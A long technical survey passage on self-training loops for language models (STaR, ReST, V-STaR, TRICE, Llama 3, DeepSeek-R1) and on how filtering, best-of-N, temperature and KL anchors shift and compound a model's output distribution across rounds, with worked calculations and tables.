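V-STaR improved on earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. The comparison with plain self-training somewhat favors V-STaR, which chose the best of 64 solutions while the plain models answered once. But V-STaR also beat a verifier trained on the same number of samples from a single round, so the repeated rounds helped. On programming, the verifier improved more than the generator between rounds, and a fourth round added only 0.3 points. Using the verifier inside the loop to choose among correct solutions for the next round brought no substantial gain.

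### Why hard problems drop out

Phan and colleagues criticised STaR for neglecting the problems that the model finds hardest. STaR roughly follows the gradient of the average success rate, and for a single problem

∇s = s · ∇ln s

The factor s gives a problem with a 1% success rate one-fiftieth the weight of one with a 50% success rate. Phan and colleagues argue for maximising the average of ln s, which removes this factor.

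Methods that sample many solutions have a similar bias. With 32 attempts per problem, a problem with a 50% success rate yields 16 correct solutions on average, and one with a 5% success rate yields 1.6. Singh and colleagues' limit of ten solutions per problem reduces this imbalance from tenfold to about sixfold, but it doesn't add solutions for problems the model never solves.

Phan and colleagues' alternative, TRICE, stores one rationale for each question, initially written with the answer as a hint. At each training step, the model makes a new attempt at a small batch of questions. A correct attempt replaces the stored rationale, and the model then trains on the stored correct rationale for each question. A question the model solves once in a hundred attempts can therefore keep contributing to training between successes. A refinement uses the incorrect attempts to make the updates less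 noisy.

The table compares the methods on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks. "Coverage" is the share of training questions for which the method found a rationale with the correct answer.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy | Coverage | GSM8K accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 91.6 | 53.5 | 80.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | – | 77.9 | – |
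| TRICE | 72.8 | 98.8 | 74.7 | 98.8 |

The coverage figures fit the criticism, but neglect of hard problems may not be STaR's main weakness. Plain rejection sampling has no memory for hard questions either, and it still beat TRICE on GSM8K. Both of those methods keep drawing new rationales, whereas STaR trains many times on the same ones. On 19 of the 27 tasks, STaR's final training loss was so low that the model would reproduce a stored rationale word for word about 99% of the time, so the next round would mostly return the same data. Phan and colleagues trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, and the results might have differed if they had trained the whole model.

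### Llama 3

Meta used rejection sampling on a much larger scale in its Llama chat models. For *Llama 2* (2023), it trained five successive versions as new human ratings came in. Only the largest model generated samples, and Meta trained the smaller models on them.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each, annotators compared pairs of responses from the latest models, rated how strongly they preferred one, and sometimes improved it by editing. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far. It then sampled 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one with the highest reward. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on these responses and other data, then trained it on the latest human comparisons. The annotators also wrote harder prompts as the models improved. The new comparisons let people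 keep correcting the reward model as the outputs changed, which deals with the weakness that Gulcehre and colleagues found in ReST.

Most of the fine-tuning data came from models, but training on such data did not always help. In early coding experiments, the largest model gained nothing from training on its own outputs and sometimes got worse. Meta then added feedback from running the code. The model wrote a programming problem, a solution and a set of tests. If the solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, and only dialogues that eventually passed every check went into the training data. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The model could change either the code or the tests after a failure, so a wrong solution could still pass if a test contained the same mistake.

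Meta also found that filtering removed hard questions. It used earlier versions of Llama 3 to judge code for correctness and style, and at first kept only examples with perfect marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta restored the scores by revising the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, probably has the fullest public account of a recent pipeline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls that account the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models followed the same recipe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still treats it as the standard reference.

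DeepSeek began with a pretrained model, V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first showing it worked solutions. The result was R1-Zero. Its success rate on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. R1-Zero then became a source of training data for R1, which DeepSeek built in four stages:

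1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a small set of long worked solutions in a readable, conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included outputs from R1-Zero that DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This worked as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
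3. **Rejection sampling.** DeepSeek sampled solutions from the model that came out of the second stage and kept about 600,000 correct ones. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that another 200,000 examples, on tasks other than reasoning, came from V3's fine-tuning data or from V3 itself. DeepSeek then ran supervised fine-tuning again on the combined set.
4. **Further reinforcement learning.** This stage used fixed rules to reward correct answers in mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it, the aim was to make the model more helpful and harmless while continuing to refine its reasoning.

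DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to produce two models and trained a successor on the filtered outputs of each. Both times, filtering and fine-tuning also let DeepSeek change how the model wrote. The third stage, for example, improved its general writing as well as its reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* puts the cold-start set at "thousands" of examples, while the textbook says more than 100,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* noted a few months after the release that neither the exact composition of this set nor the data for the second stage was known. The later version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), came with a supplement on the training.

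Like STaR, this pipeline depended on a base model that could already solve some of the problems. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if the correct answer is among a model's 15 most probable guesses, training can make it the most probable one. V3-Base was already more accurate on reasoning problems than older models such as GPT-4o.

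### What people still supply

None of these methods removes human input altogether, though the kind and amount vary a good deal.

| Method | Problems or prompts | Basis of the filter | Human solutions or responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Existing question sets, program-generated sums | Answer keys | About ten worked examples |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (Yuan and colleagues) | 7,473 word problems | Answer key, calculation check | A solution to every problem, kept in training |
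| ReST | Sentences to translate | Human preferences, through a reward model | Human translations, kept in training |
| ReST-EM | Competition mathematics and programming problems | Answer keys, program tests | A few worked examples in the prompt |
| V-STaR | Mathematics and programming problems | Answer keys, program tests | Original solutions, kept in training |
| TRICE | Existing question sets | Answer keys | None required beyond the answers |
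| Llama 3 | Annotators' prompts, model-written coding problems | Human comparisons, answer keys, running code | Edited responses and a small curated set |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning problems and general requests | Fixed rules and reward models | Annotators' corrections to the cold-start data |

Part of Llama 3's training used coding problems and tests written by a model, so people supplied neither the individual questions nor the answers, although the model based its problems on existing code. TRICE needed no human reasoning beyond what the base model had picked up in earlier training, because it could write its own first examples and check them against the answers.

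The data used to train base models also contain more model-written text than they used to. According to Science News, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3-Base may have included text from OpenAI's models or others. V3-Base, the starting point for R1, may therefore have partly learned to imitate other language models, some of which had already been through this kind of training.

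## How one round moves the distribution

In a self-training loop, the rule for choosing which outputs to train on determines how the model changes. To show what a rule does, this section starts with a single problem and assumes that the model fits the kept outputs exactly and that there are so many samples that chance has no effect. Neither assumption holds in real training, and later parts of the section drop both.

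### Pass/fail filters

Let p be the pass rate, the probability that an output of π0 passes the filter. After an exact fit, π1(y|x) is π0(y|x)/p for outputs that pass and zero for those that fail. In statistical terms, π1 is π0 conditioned on passing. If π0 uses one correct method 4% of the time and another 1% of the time, and nothing else passes, π1 uses them 80% and 20% of the time. Both become 20 times as likely, so the first is still four times as common as the second.

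Since π1/π0 equals 1/p for every output that π1 can produce, the average log-ratio is simple:

KL(π1‖π0) = −ln p

At p = 0.05, the KL divergence is 3.0 nats, as in the ReST-EM example. If the first round of pass/fail training is ideal, every output then passes the same filter, so p is 1 in the second round and the distribution doesn't move any further.

That step is also the shortest one available. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls π1 the filtered model and proves that no other distribution that always passes is as close to π0 in KL divergence. For any distribution q that always passes,

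KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖π1) − ln p

and the first term on the right is zero only when q is π1. A model that always used the rarer of the two methods would pass every time too, but at a cost of 4.6 nats. Plain reinforcement learning on a pass/fail reward has no reason to prefer one over the other, since both earn the maximum. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does aim at the filtered model, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out.

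If training raises the pass rate only to some level μ, the smallest possible cost is

μ·ln(μ/p) + (1 − μ)·ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − p)]

If the model starts with a 5% pass rate, its distance from π0 is 0.83 nats when the pass rate reaches 50% and 2.4 nats when it reaches 90%. Further rounds can raise the pass rate again, but the distance never exceeds 3.0 nats as long as the proportions among the correct answers, and among the wrong ones, stay the same.

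One round moves the distribution further from π0 on harder problems. The shift is 2.8 nats for a problem that π0 solves once in 16 attempts, and 6.9 nats for one that it solves once in a thousand. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive the same logarithmic growth in *Mining or Synthesis?* and argue that it makes training on rare successes less stable.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, even if all of them are bad. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reweights each output according to its rank among π0's outputs, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

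Suppose each output is so rare that it will hardly ever turn up twice in one batch, and let u be the share of π0's outputs that score lower than a given output y. If y is drawn, it has the top score when the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Since y could be any of the N draws, picking the top scorer multiplies y's probability by N·u^(N−1). With N = 4, the best outputs become four times as likely and the median output half as likely. With N = 16, the best become 16 times as likely and the median output about 2,000 times less likely.

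Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning outputs gives ln N − (N−1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.84 nats for N = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers had often used it as the exact value. If no output has a probability above δ, the true value is at most 2N(N−1)δ lower, so the formula is usually close for long solutions. It can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

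Meta sampled 10 to 30 outputs per prompt for Llama 3, which would limit the distance moved in each round to 1.4 nats for 10 samples and 2.4 nats for 30, if the model fitted the winners exactly. The benefit of moving further shrinks quickly. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-N output beats a fresh output from π0 at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16.

Best-of-N uses only the rank of each output, so a tiny difference in reward between two outputs moves the model as far as a huge one. An absurdly high score for one strange output also gives it no extra weight, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method harder to exploit. Some output always ranks highest, so best-of-N, unlike a pass/fail filter, moves the model again in the next round. Repeating it is in effect the same as using a larger N.

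### Temperature and truncation

Sampling settings can shift the model's distribution even if developers keep every output. Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 therefore favours tokens that are already likely.

Suppose an answer is a single token, and π0 gives 60% to a common wrong answer, 30% to the right one and 10% to another wrong one. Training on samples drawn at T = 0.5 changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%. A second round makes them 94%, 6% and 0.1%. The right answer would have gained in the same way if it had been the most likely one, which is the idea behind "sharpening" theories of self-improvement. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves that temperatures multiply, so two rounds at 0.5 are equivalent to one at 0.25.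 Further rounds keep changing the distribution until the most likely answer has all the probability.

Zhang and colleagues sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and trained the model on these solutions without checking whether any of them worked. A version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters then solved 55.3% of new programming problems in one attempt, up from 42.4%. This gain is not clear evidence for sharpening, because five of the six models in the study sampled at temperatures above 1, which flattens the distribution. Most of them also used truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling. The 30-billion-parameter model, for example, sampled at a temperature of 1.6 from at most the 20 most likely tokens, and from fewer if a smaller set already covered 80% of the probability.

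Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, and truncation removes the stray alternatives. At a "fork", several continuations are reasonable, and the high temperature makes their probabilities more even. No single temperature achieves both effects in the original model, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% as the temperature varied. In a more extreme run, they sampled at T = 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, yet training on them raised the score to 48.1%, provided the model used truncation during the test. So the improvement cannot have come mainly from imitating good programs.

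Samples drawn at T = 1 without truncation follow the model's own distribution. Zhang and colleagues show that the average training update is then exactly zero.

### Why real loops keep moving

An exact fit is often impossible because the network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman gives a small example with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. About 35% of the base model's sequences pass. The trained model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first. Its closest fit to the filtered model, by the measure that rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses, passes only 39% of the time. Another round has plenty of room to raise that rate, but a model of this kind that always passes can produce at most three of the nine valid sequences. When Dymetman trained it by reinforcement learning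 with a very weak penalty for moving away from the base model, it produced 0, 0, 0 almost every time.

**Sampling noise** can move a model even when every output passes the filter. Suppose a model uses two correct methods equally often, and each round fits it exactly to ten of its own samples. The samples usually won't split five to five, and the next round starts from whatever split they produce. The chance that two outputs use different methods falls by a tenth per round on average, from 50% to 17% after ten rounds, and eventually one method disappears. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. An ideal update leaves the mix of correct answers unchanged. But repeated training on a model's own samples lowers its expected entropy (a measure of variety) even though the average update is zero, provided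 the entropy function meets a condition on its shape. Using more samples slows this decline but doesn't stop it.

The effect of filter errors depends on whether they are random or consistent. If a filter accepts each output with some probability, the kept outputs follow the model's distribution reweighted by that probability. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates this classical result. Each later round applies the same reweighting again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each round for a model that starts at 5% and fits the kept data exactly.

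| Round | Exact filter | Filter passes each wrong answer 10% of the time | Filter always passes one kind of wrong answer, 1% of π0's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 100 | 34 | 83 |
| 2 | 100 | 84 | 83 |
| 3 | 100 | 98 | 83 |

Random errors keep changing the model's outputs from round to round, here in a good direction, but errors can also push them in a less helpful one. For example, if a judge passes 90% of short correct proofs and 60% of long ones, the ratio of long to short correct proofs falls by a third in every round, even though the model is no more correct than before.

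If the filter makes the same errors every round, the distribution stops changing, but it still contains flawed outputs. An answer key makes this kind of error when it accepts unsound reasoning that reaches the right final answer. In the last column of the table, flawed outputs grow from 1% to 17% in one round and stay there. If the filter changes between rounds, as when the latest model judges its own outputs, the distribution that the loop moves toward changes too.

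A checker's errors matter most on hard problems. If a checker passes 5% of wrong answers, about 5% of the answers it passes are wrong when the model solves the problem half the time, but 49% are wrong when the model solves it one time in 20. Rao and colleagues asked human experts to re-examine mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had passed. The experts rejected 28% of solutions to problems that took one or two attempts to get a pass, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models given the same task rejected only 24% and 13% of the hardest group, so an audit by another model may make the filter look much better than it is.

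**Generalisation** extends the shift to problems where no filter was applied. Zhang and colleagues trained models only on programming, then tested them on other tasks. The 30-billion-parameter models changed little, but a small Llama model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, largely because it kept answering with blocks of code when the answer should have been a number. Another small model's score at predicting what code would do rose by nearly ten percentage points. Generalisation can also restart a loop that seemed to have finished. If training on solved problems helps the model produce its first correct sample for an unsolved one, that problem adds training data in the next round.

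Easy problems supply most of the kept data unless developers intervene, a bias that Phan and colleagues criticised in STaR. Training on the same number of solutions to each problem largely corrects this bias, because it roughly follows the gradient of the average logarithm of the pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts that objective with the average pass rate.

When the model already solves a problem every time, the kept solutions are a fair sample of its outputs, so training on them does not systematically change how it answers that problem. The training still adds noise and influences the model's habits on other problems. Having too many easy problems in the training data therefore cannot by itself sustain systematic change over repeated rounds, but it does affect the direction of change while harder problems remain unsolved.

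### Measuring the movement

The usual way to estimate KL(π1‖π0) is to draw outputs from π1, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences. For the problem whose pass rate went from 5% to 50%, 100 samples would give about 0.83 nats, with a standard error of 0.15.

This estimate can miss rare outputs. Suppose one output in a thousand is a long text whose log-probability has risen by 1,000 nats. It adds one nat to the true divergence, but a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of not containing it. Even a perfect estimate can be falsely reassuring, since a rare harmful action can become far more likely while the divergence stays tiny. The estimate also applies only to the prompts in the test set, so it could easily have missed the small Llama model's trouble with mathematics.

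A single total also mixes the intended improvement with everything else. For a pass/fail filter it splits into three parts, where p₁ is the new pass rate:

KL(π1‖π0) = cost of changing the pass rate + p₁ · KL among passing outputs + (1 − p₁) · KL among failing outputs

If the total divergence were 8 nats and the pass rate had risen from 5% to 50%, that rise would account for 0.83 nats, and the other 7.17 would come from changes in how the model writes its correct and incorrect answers. Huang and colleagues use a measure of this kind that compares only the correct answers. When they trained a small Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, penalising this measure preserved the variety of correct answers and reduced accuracy less than penalising the whole divergence did.

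With best-of-N, developers can report the formula's value without sampling, but the formula describes the distribution they were aiming for, and the trained model's distribution may differ from it. Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator that uses π0's probability for each winning output, which corrects the formula when outputs repeat. The estimator still describes best-of-N sampling, so measuring a model trained on the winners requires that model's own probabilities.

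Perplexity under the base model is another common measure. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that π0 assigns to π1's outputs, so it is low when π0 gives those outputs high probability. KL divergence subtracts π1's own entropy from that average, but perplexity does not, so perplexity can fall even as π1 moves away from π0. In the single-token example, sharpening π0 at T = 0.5 moves the model away from π0 but lowers the perplexity from 2.5 to 2.0. Kruszewski and colleagues found a similar problem among models trained to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. One model, trained with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO, gave the same proof all 16 times, yet its perplexity under the base model was much like that of the other models.

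Measures of diversity would detect this. Kruszewski and colleagues counted how often each proof step and each earlier theorem appeared in 256 attempts at a problem, and calculated the entropy of those counts. Models with more varied proofs tended to solve more problems in 256 attempts but fewer in a single attempt. The GRPO model was well ahead of the base model with one attempt per problem, but the base model caught up by about 16 attempts.

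A diversity score doesn't show which methods a model uses, however, so a model could replace all its old methods with an equal number of new ones and score the same. Total entropy can also fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, even if it keeps every correct method it had. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Comparing the entropy of correct answers alone removes this effect, but it requires a reliable filter and enough correct samples, which are scarcest on the hardest problems.

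## Whether per-round limits add up to an overall limit

Limiting how far a model moves in each round may not limit how far it moves in total. That depends on how developers measure distance and on whether they measure it each round from the original model or from the latest one.

### KL divergence

Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance under π0, a 1% chance under π1 and a 10% chance under π2, and nothing else about the outputs changes. The first step costs 0.08 nats and the second 0.14, but KL(π2‖π0) is 1.06 nats, more than four times their sum. An exact identity explains the gap:

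KL(π2‖π0) = KL(π2‖π1) + Σ π2(y) · ln[π1(y)/π0(y)]

The last term resembles the divergence for the first step, except that it averages over outputs from π2 instead of π1. The first step made the event 10,000 times as likely, but this added little divergence because π1 still produced the event only 1% of the time. Since π2 produces it 10% of the time, the same change now contributes 0.91 nats.

Making the per-round limit smaller doesn't solve the problem. The table shows what happens to events of different rarity over two rounds, each of which reaches a limit of 0.1 nats.

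| Probability under π0 | Under π1 | Under π2 | KL(π2‖π0), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 1.2% | 8.7% | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.47% | 6.0% | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.045% | 3.1% | 6.9 |

For any positive limit, the total grows without bound as the starting probability approaches zero. The last row is plausible, since a particular text of several hundred words can easily have a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

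For ordinary events the effect is milder but still large. Three rounds of 0.1 nats can take the success rate in the arithmetic example from 5% to 58%, which is 1.08 nats from π0. Over short distances KL behaves like a squared length, so ten small steps in the same direction produce about a hundred times the divergence of one. If the second round undoes the first, the divergence from π0 is zero. The sum of the per-round divergences is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the overall divergence from π0.

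### Total variation and the largest log-ratio

Per-round limits on total variation distance add up to an overall limit, because the distance between the first model and the last is never more than the sum of the distances moved in each round. If each round moves the model by at most 0.01, ten rounds move it by at most 0.1.

Developers usually limit KL divergence rather than total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a limit of 0.02 nats per round keeps total variation to at most 0.1 per round. Over ten rounds these limits add up to 1, which is no limit at all because total variation can never exceed 1. The bound isn't especially loose here, since ten rounds of 0.02 nats could raise a success rate from 5% to 88%.

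The largest log-ratio is the maximum of ln[π1(y)/π0(y)] over all outputs. For any single output, the log-ratios of successive rounds add exactly, so the largest log-ratio over the whole run is at most the sum of the largest ones in each round. It equals that sum if the same output gains the most in every round. If no output can more than double in probability in one round, then after ten rounds no event can be more than 1,024 times as likely as it was under π0. An event that started with a one-in-a-million chance would then have a chance of at most about 0.1%. After twenty rounds, the bound for that event exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the event's probability.

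KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so it can't exceed the largest log-ratio. If the largest log-ratio in each round is at most c, the total KL after t rounds is therefore at most tc. But the usual penalty applies to the average, and checking the maximum over every possible text would take an infeasible number of samples.

### Repeated best-of-N and quantilization

For best-of-N, the combined effect of repeated rounds can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model learns to reproduce the best of four samples from π0, and developers then take the best of four samples from that model. Each of these four is already the best of four, so the winner is the best of 16 samples from π0. Sessa and colleagues point out that, in general, M rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round of best-of-Nᴹ.

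With N = 4, each round moves the model 0.64 nats from the previous one. Five rounds amount to best-of-1,024, which is 5.9 nats from the starting model by the usual formula, ln N − (N−1)/N, while the five steps sum to only 3.2 nats. Once the equivalent N is large, each further round adds about ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the total, although it still moves the model only 0.64 nats from the previous one.

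A related method keeps a fixed fraction of the outputs. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed that a system choose at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted base distribution instead of always picking the highest-scoring action. With q = 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected value of any non-negative harm is at most ten times as large. In general the factor is 1/q, and the limit holds even if nobody can say in advance what the harm is.

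The guarantee weakens quickly if developers repeatedly train a model to imitate the quantilizer and then quantilize that model. If the scores stay the same, k rounds select the top qᵏ of the original outputs, which can make an output up to 1/qᵏ times as likely as it was originally. Three rounds at 10% select the top 0.1%, so an output can become a thousand times as likely. If the scores change between rounds, 1/qᵏ is still the best general bound.

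For a quantilizer, the per-round KL divergences do add exactly. Each round multiplies the probability of every surviving output by the same factor, so the average log-ratio equals the largest one. The table compares best-of-4 with a quantilizer that keeps the top quarter. Both can make the best outputs four times as likely in each round. All divergences are in nats.

| Rounds | Equivalent N | Best-of-4, sum of steps | Best-of-4, actual total | Top quarter, actual total |
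|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.27 | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 64 | 1.91 | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.55 | 4.55 | 5.55 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.18 | 5.93 | 6.93 |

Sessa and colleagues used this compounding deliberately. Sampling from best-of-N directly takes a lot of compute when N is large, so they trained a model towards the best of two or four samples from an anchor and periodically replaced the anchor with the latest model. On a summarisation task, they compared this with single-stage training towards best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. The single-stage runs levelled off, soonest for the smallest N, while the repeated version kept gaining reward and moving away from π0. It gained about as much reward per nat of distance as the single-stage runs.

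Their final method uses best-of-2 and an anchor whose weights are a running average of the model's weights. In a test on Google's Gemma 7B, the KL divergence from the original model rose linearly throughout training, much as expected from the formula. An extra penalty for moving away from the anchor slowed this increase in a smaller Gemma model. Google used the method for several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

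### Fixed and moving anchors

Many training schemes maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from an anchor, where β sets the strength of the penalty. As Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, set out, this problem has exactly one solution:

π(y|x) = anchor(y|x) · exp[r(x,y)/β] / Z(x)

Here r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

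If the anchor is always π0, every round has the same solution, and extra rounds only bring the model closer to it. If the reward lies between 0 and r_max, no output can become more than exp(r_max/β) times as likely as it was under π0, so the solution's KL divergence from π0 is at most r_max/β. If the anchor is instead the latest model, each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(r/β) before normalization. After t rounds the exponent is t·r/β, the same as in a single round with β divided by t.

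In the arithmetic problem, the initial success rate is 5%, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and β = 0.5. With a fixed anchor, the success rate settles at 28%, which is 0.28 nats from π0. With a moving anchor, it is 28% after one round, 74% after two and 96% after three, when the distance from π0 is 2.7 nats. If every round uses the same pass/fail reward, the distance can't exceed 3.0 nats. A reward model with finer scores can keep giving higher scores to ever rarer outputs, and for long texts the limit could be hundreds of nats.

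Xiong and colleagues treat a fixed anchor as a way to balance reward against closeness to π0, and a moving anchor as a way to maximize reward alone.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares replacing the anchor in each iteration with keeping the first anchor and dividing β by the iteration number. The two methods would have the same solution if every earlier iteration had fully converged, but in practice replacing the anchor worked better. Dividing β still worked better than leaving it constant. The paper suggests that a recent anchor helps by holding the model near good outputs it has already found. Shu and colleagues treat each imperfect fit in a run with a moving anchor as a departure from the ideal path that adds to the earlier ones.

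The cap set by a fixed anchor can be very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, it is 20 nats, enough for an output to become almost 500 million times as likely. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write summaries of at most 53 tokens. With a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the trained model ended 16.3 nats from the starting model, which means its summaries had become about 12 million times as likely on a geometric average.

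Chang and colleagues also analysed an update that uses both kinds of anchor. It penalises distance from the original model with strength λ and distance from the latest model with strength 1/η. They prove that, for the choice of the next token at any point in the text, the KL divergence of the t-th model from the original (counting the original as the first) is at most

r_max · (t − 1)/λ

Each update minimises the penalised objective, so it can't do worse on that objective than leaving the model unchanged. Any increase in distance from the original must therefore be offset by a gain in reward, which is at most r_max per update.

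This bound grows by the same amount every round, but the update rule implies a bound that stays constant. Each update keeps a fraction 1/(1 + ηλ) of the accumulated log-ratio and adds at most η·r_max/(1 + ηλ). These contributions form a geometric series whose sum never exceeds r_max/λ. With r_max = 1 and λ = 0.1, the published bound for the hundredth model is 990 nats, while the constant bound is 10 nats however long training continues. Both figures apply to a single token, so the bound for a whole answer could be many times larger. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, λ is zero and there is no constant bound.

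Best-of-N needs a stronger pull towards π0 because each round ranks outputs against the latest model. Five rounds of best-of-4 therefore amount to best-of-1,024. If every round used π0's ranking instead, the rounds' exponents would add and the result would be only best-of-16.

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) studied a version that mixes the original model, π0, back in. In a simple case, each round multiplies the best-of-N distribution raised to the power 1 − w by π0 raised to the power w, then rescales the result. They prove that this kind of process converges to the solution of a game with a KL penalty for moving away from π0. Without the mixing, it converges to the solution of the game with no penalty.

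The theorem assumes a finite set of outputs, so it doesn't guarantee that the limit is nearby. If individual outputs are rare, the best-of-N formula implies that the drift levels off only when w, the original model's weight in each round, is greater than 1 − 1/N. With N = 4 and w = 0.8, the total drift never exceeds that of a single best-of-4. With w = 0.5, the drift after one, two and three rounds equals that of best-of-2.5, best-of-5.5 and best-of-11.5, and it keeps growing until a few outputs dominate.

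### Restarting from the base weights

STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model, π0, in every round. This only changes where the optimisation begins and doesn't penalise distance from π0, as a fixed anchor would. If the new model fits the latest model's kept outputs exactly, it ends up with their distribution wherever its weights started. In that case, five rounds of best-of-4 would still give best-of-1,024, even with a restart each time.

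Restarting can hold a model back if training stops before it fits the data. It also discards weight changes that the kept outputs don't reflect, which may be part of why Singh and colleagues got better results on a separate programming test when they restarted. Neither effect limits the total, and longer training weakens the first.

### How errors grow in gradual self-training

Separate theoretical work examines how quickly errors accumulate when a classifier is trained on its own labels and the data change a little each round. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied this with a classifier that predicted gender from American school portraits. They trained it on labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935, and it was 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Training it on its own labels for the later photographs raised accuracy to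 77%. When they instead worked forward through unlabelled photographs from the years between, having the classifier label the photographs at each stage and retraining it on those labels, accuracy rose to 84%.

The setting resembles training a language model in rounds, with harder problems each round and the model's own answers as the answer key. An exact external answer key would keep wrong final answers from carrying over into later rounds.

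Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, one round has the following effect:

new loss ≤ [2/(1 − ρR)] · old loss + best achievable loss + sampling error

The loss runs from 0 to 1 and gives a partial penalty to points that are on the right side of the boundary but too close to it. The theorem requires ρ, the farthest any data point moves between rounds, to be smaller than 1/R, the margin the classifier is trained to keep between its boundary and the data. Even if the points barely move, the bound multiplies the old loss by at least 2 every round. A classifier that starts with a 1% loss has a bound above 100% after six rounds, even with unlimited data.

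They also showed that losses can grow this fast. In their example, the data lie on a line and the classifier's boundary is at 0. Negative examples sit at −10. Most positive examples sit at 1, but a few, say 1% of all the data, sit at −0.1, where the classifier mislabels them. In the first round, a batch half as large as this group moves from 1 to 0.5. The classifier still labels the batch correctly, and retraining leaves the boundary where it was. In the second round, the batch moves to −0.1 and is misclassified. The next batch is twice as large, and so on. The error rate rises every two rounds, from 1% to 1.5%, 2.5%, 4.5% and 8.5%, until all the positive examples are misclassified. No point ever moves more than 0.6 in one round, and a boundary at −5 would have classified every point correctly in every round.

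Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that looks far more optimistic:

final loss ≤ initial loss + O(TΔ + T/√n) + smaller terms

T is the number of rounds, n is the number of examples per round, and Δ is the average distance between successive data distributions, measured by how far points have to move to turn one distribution into the next. In the new bound, losses add instead of multiplying. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the bound as exponentially tighter in its dependence on T in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, an extended version of the work.

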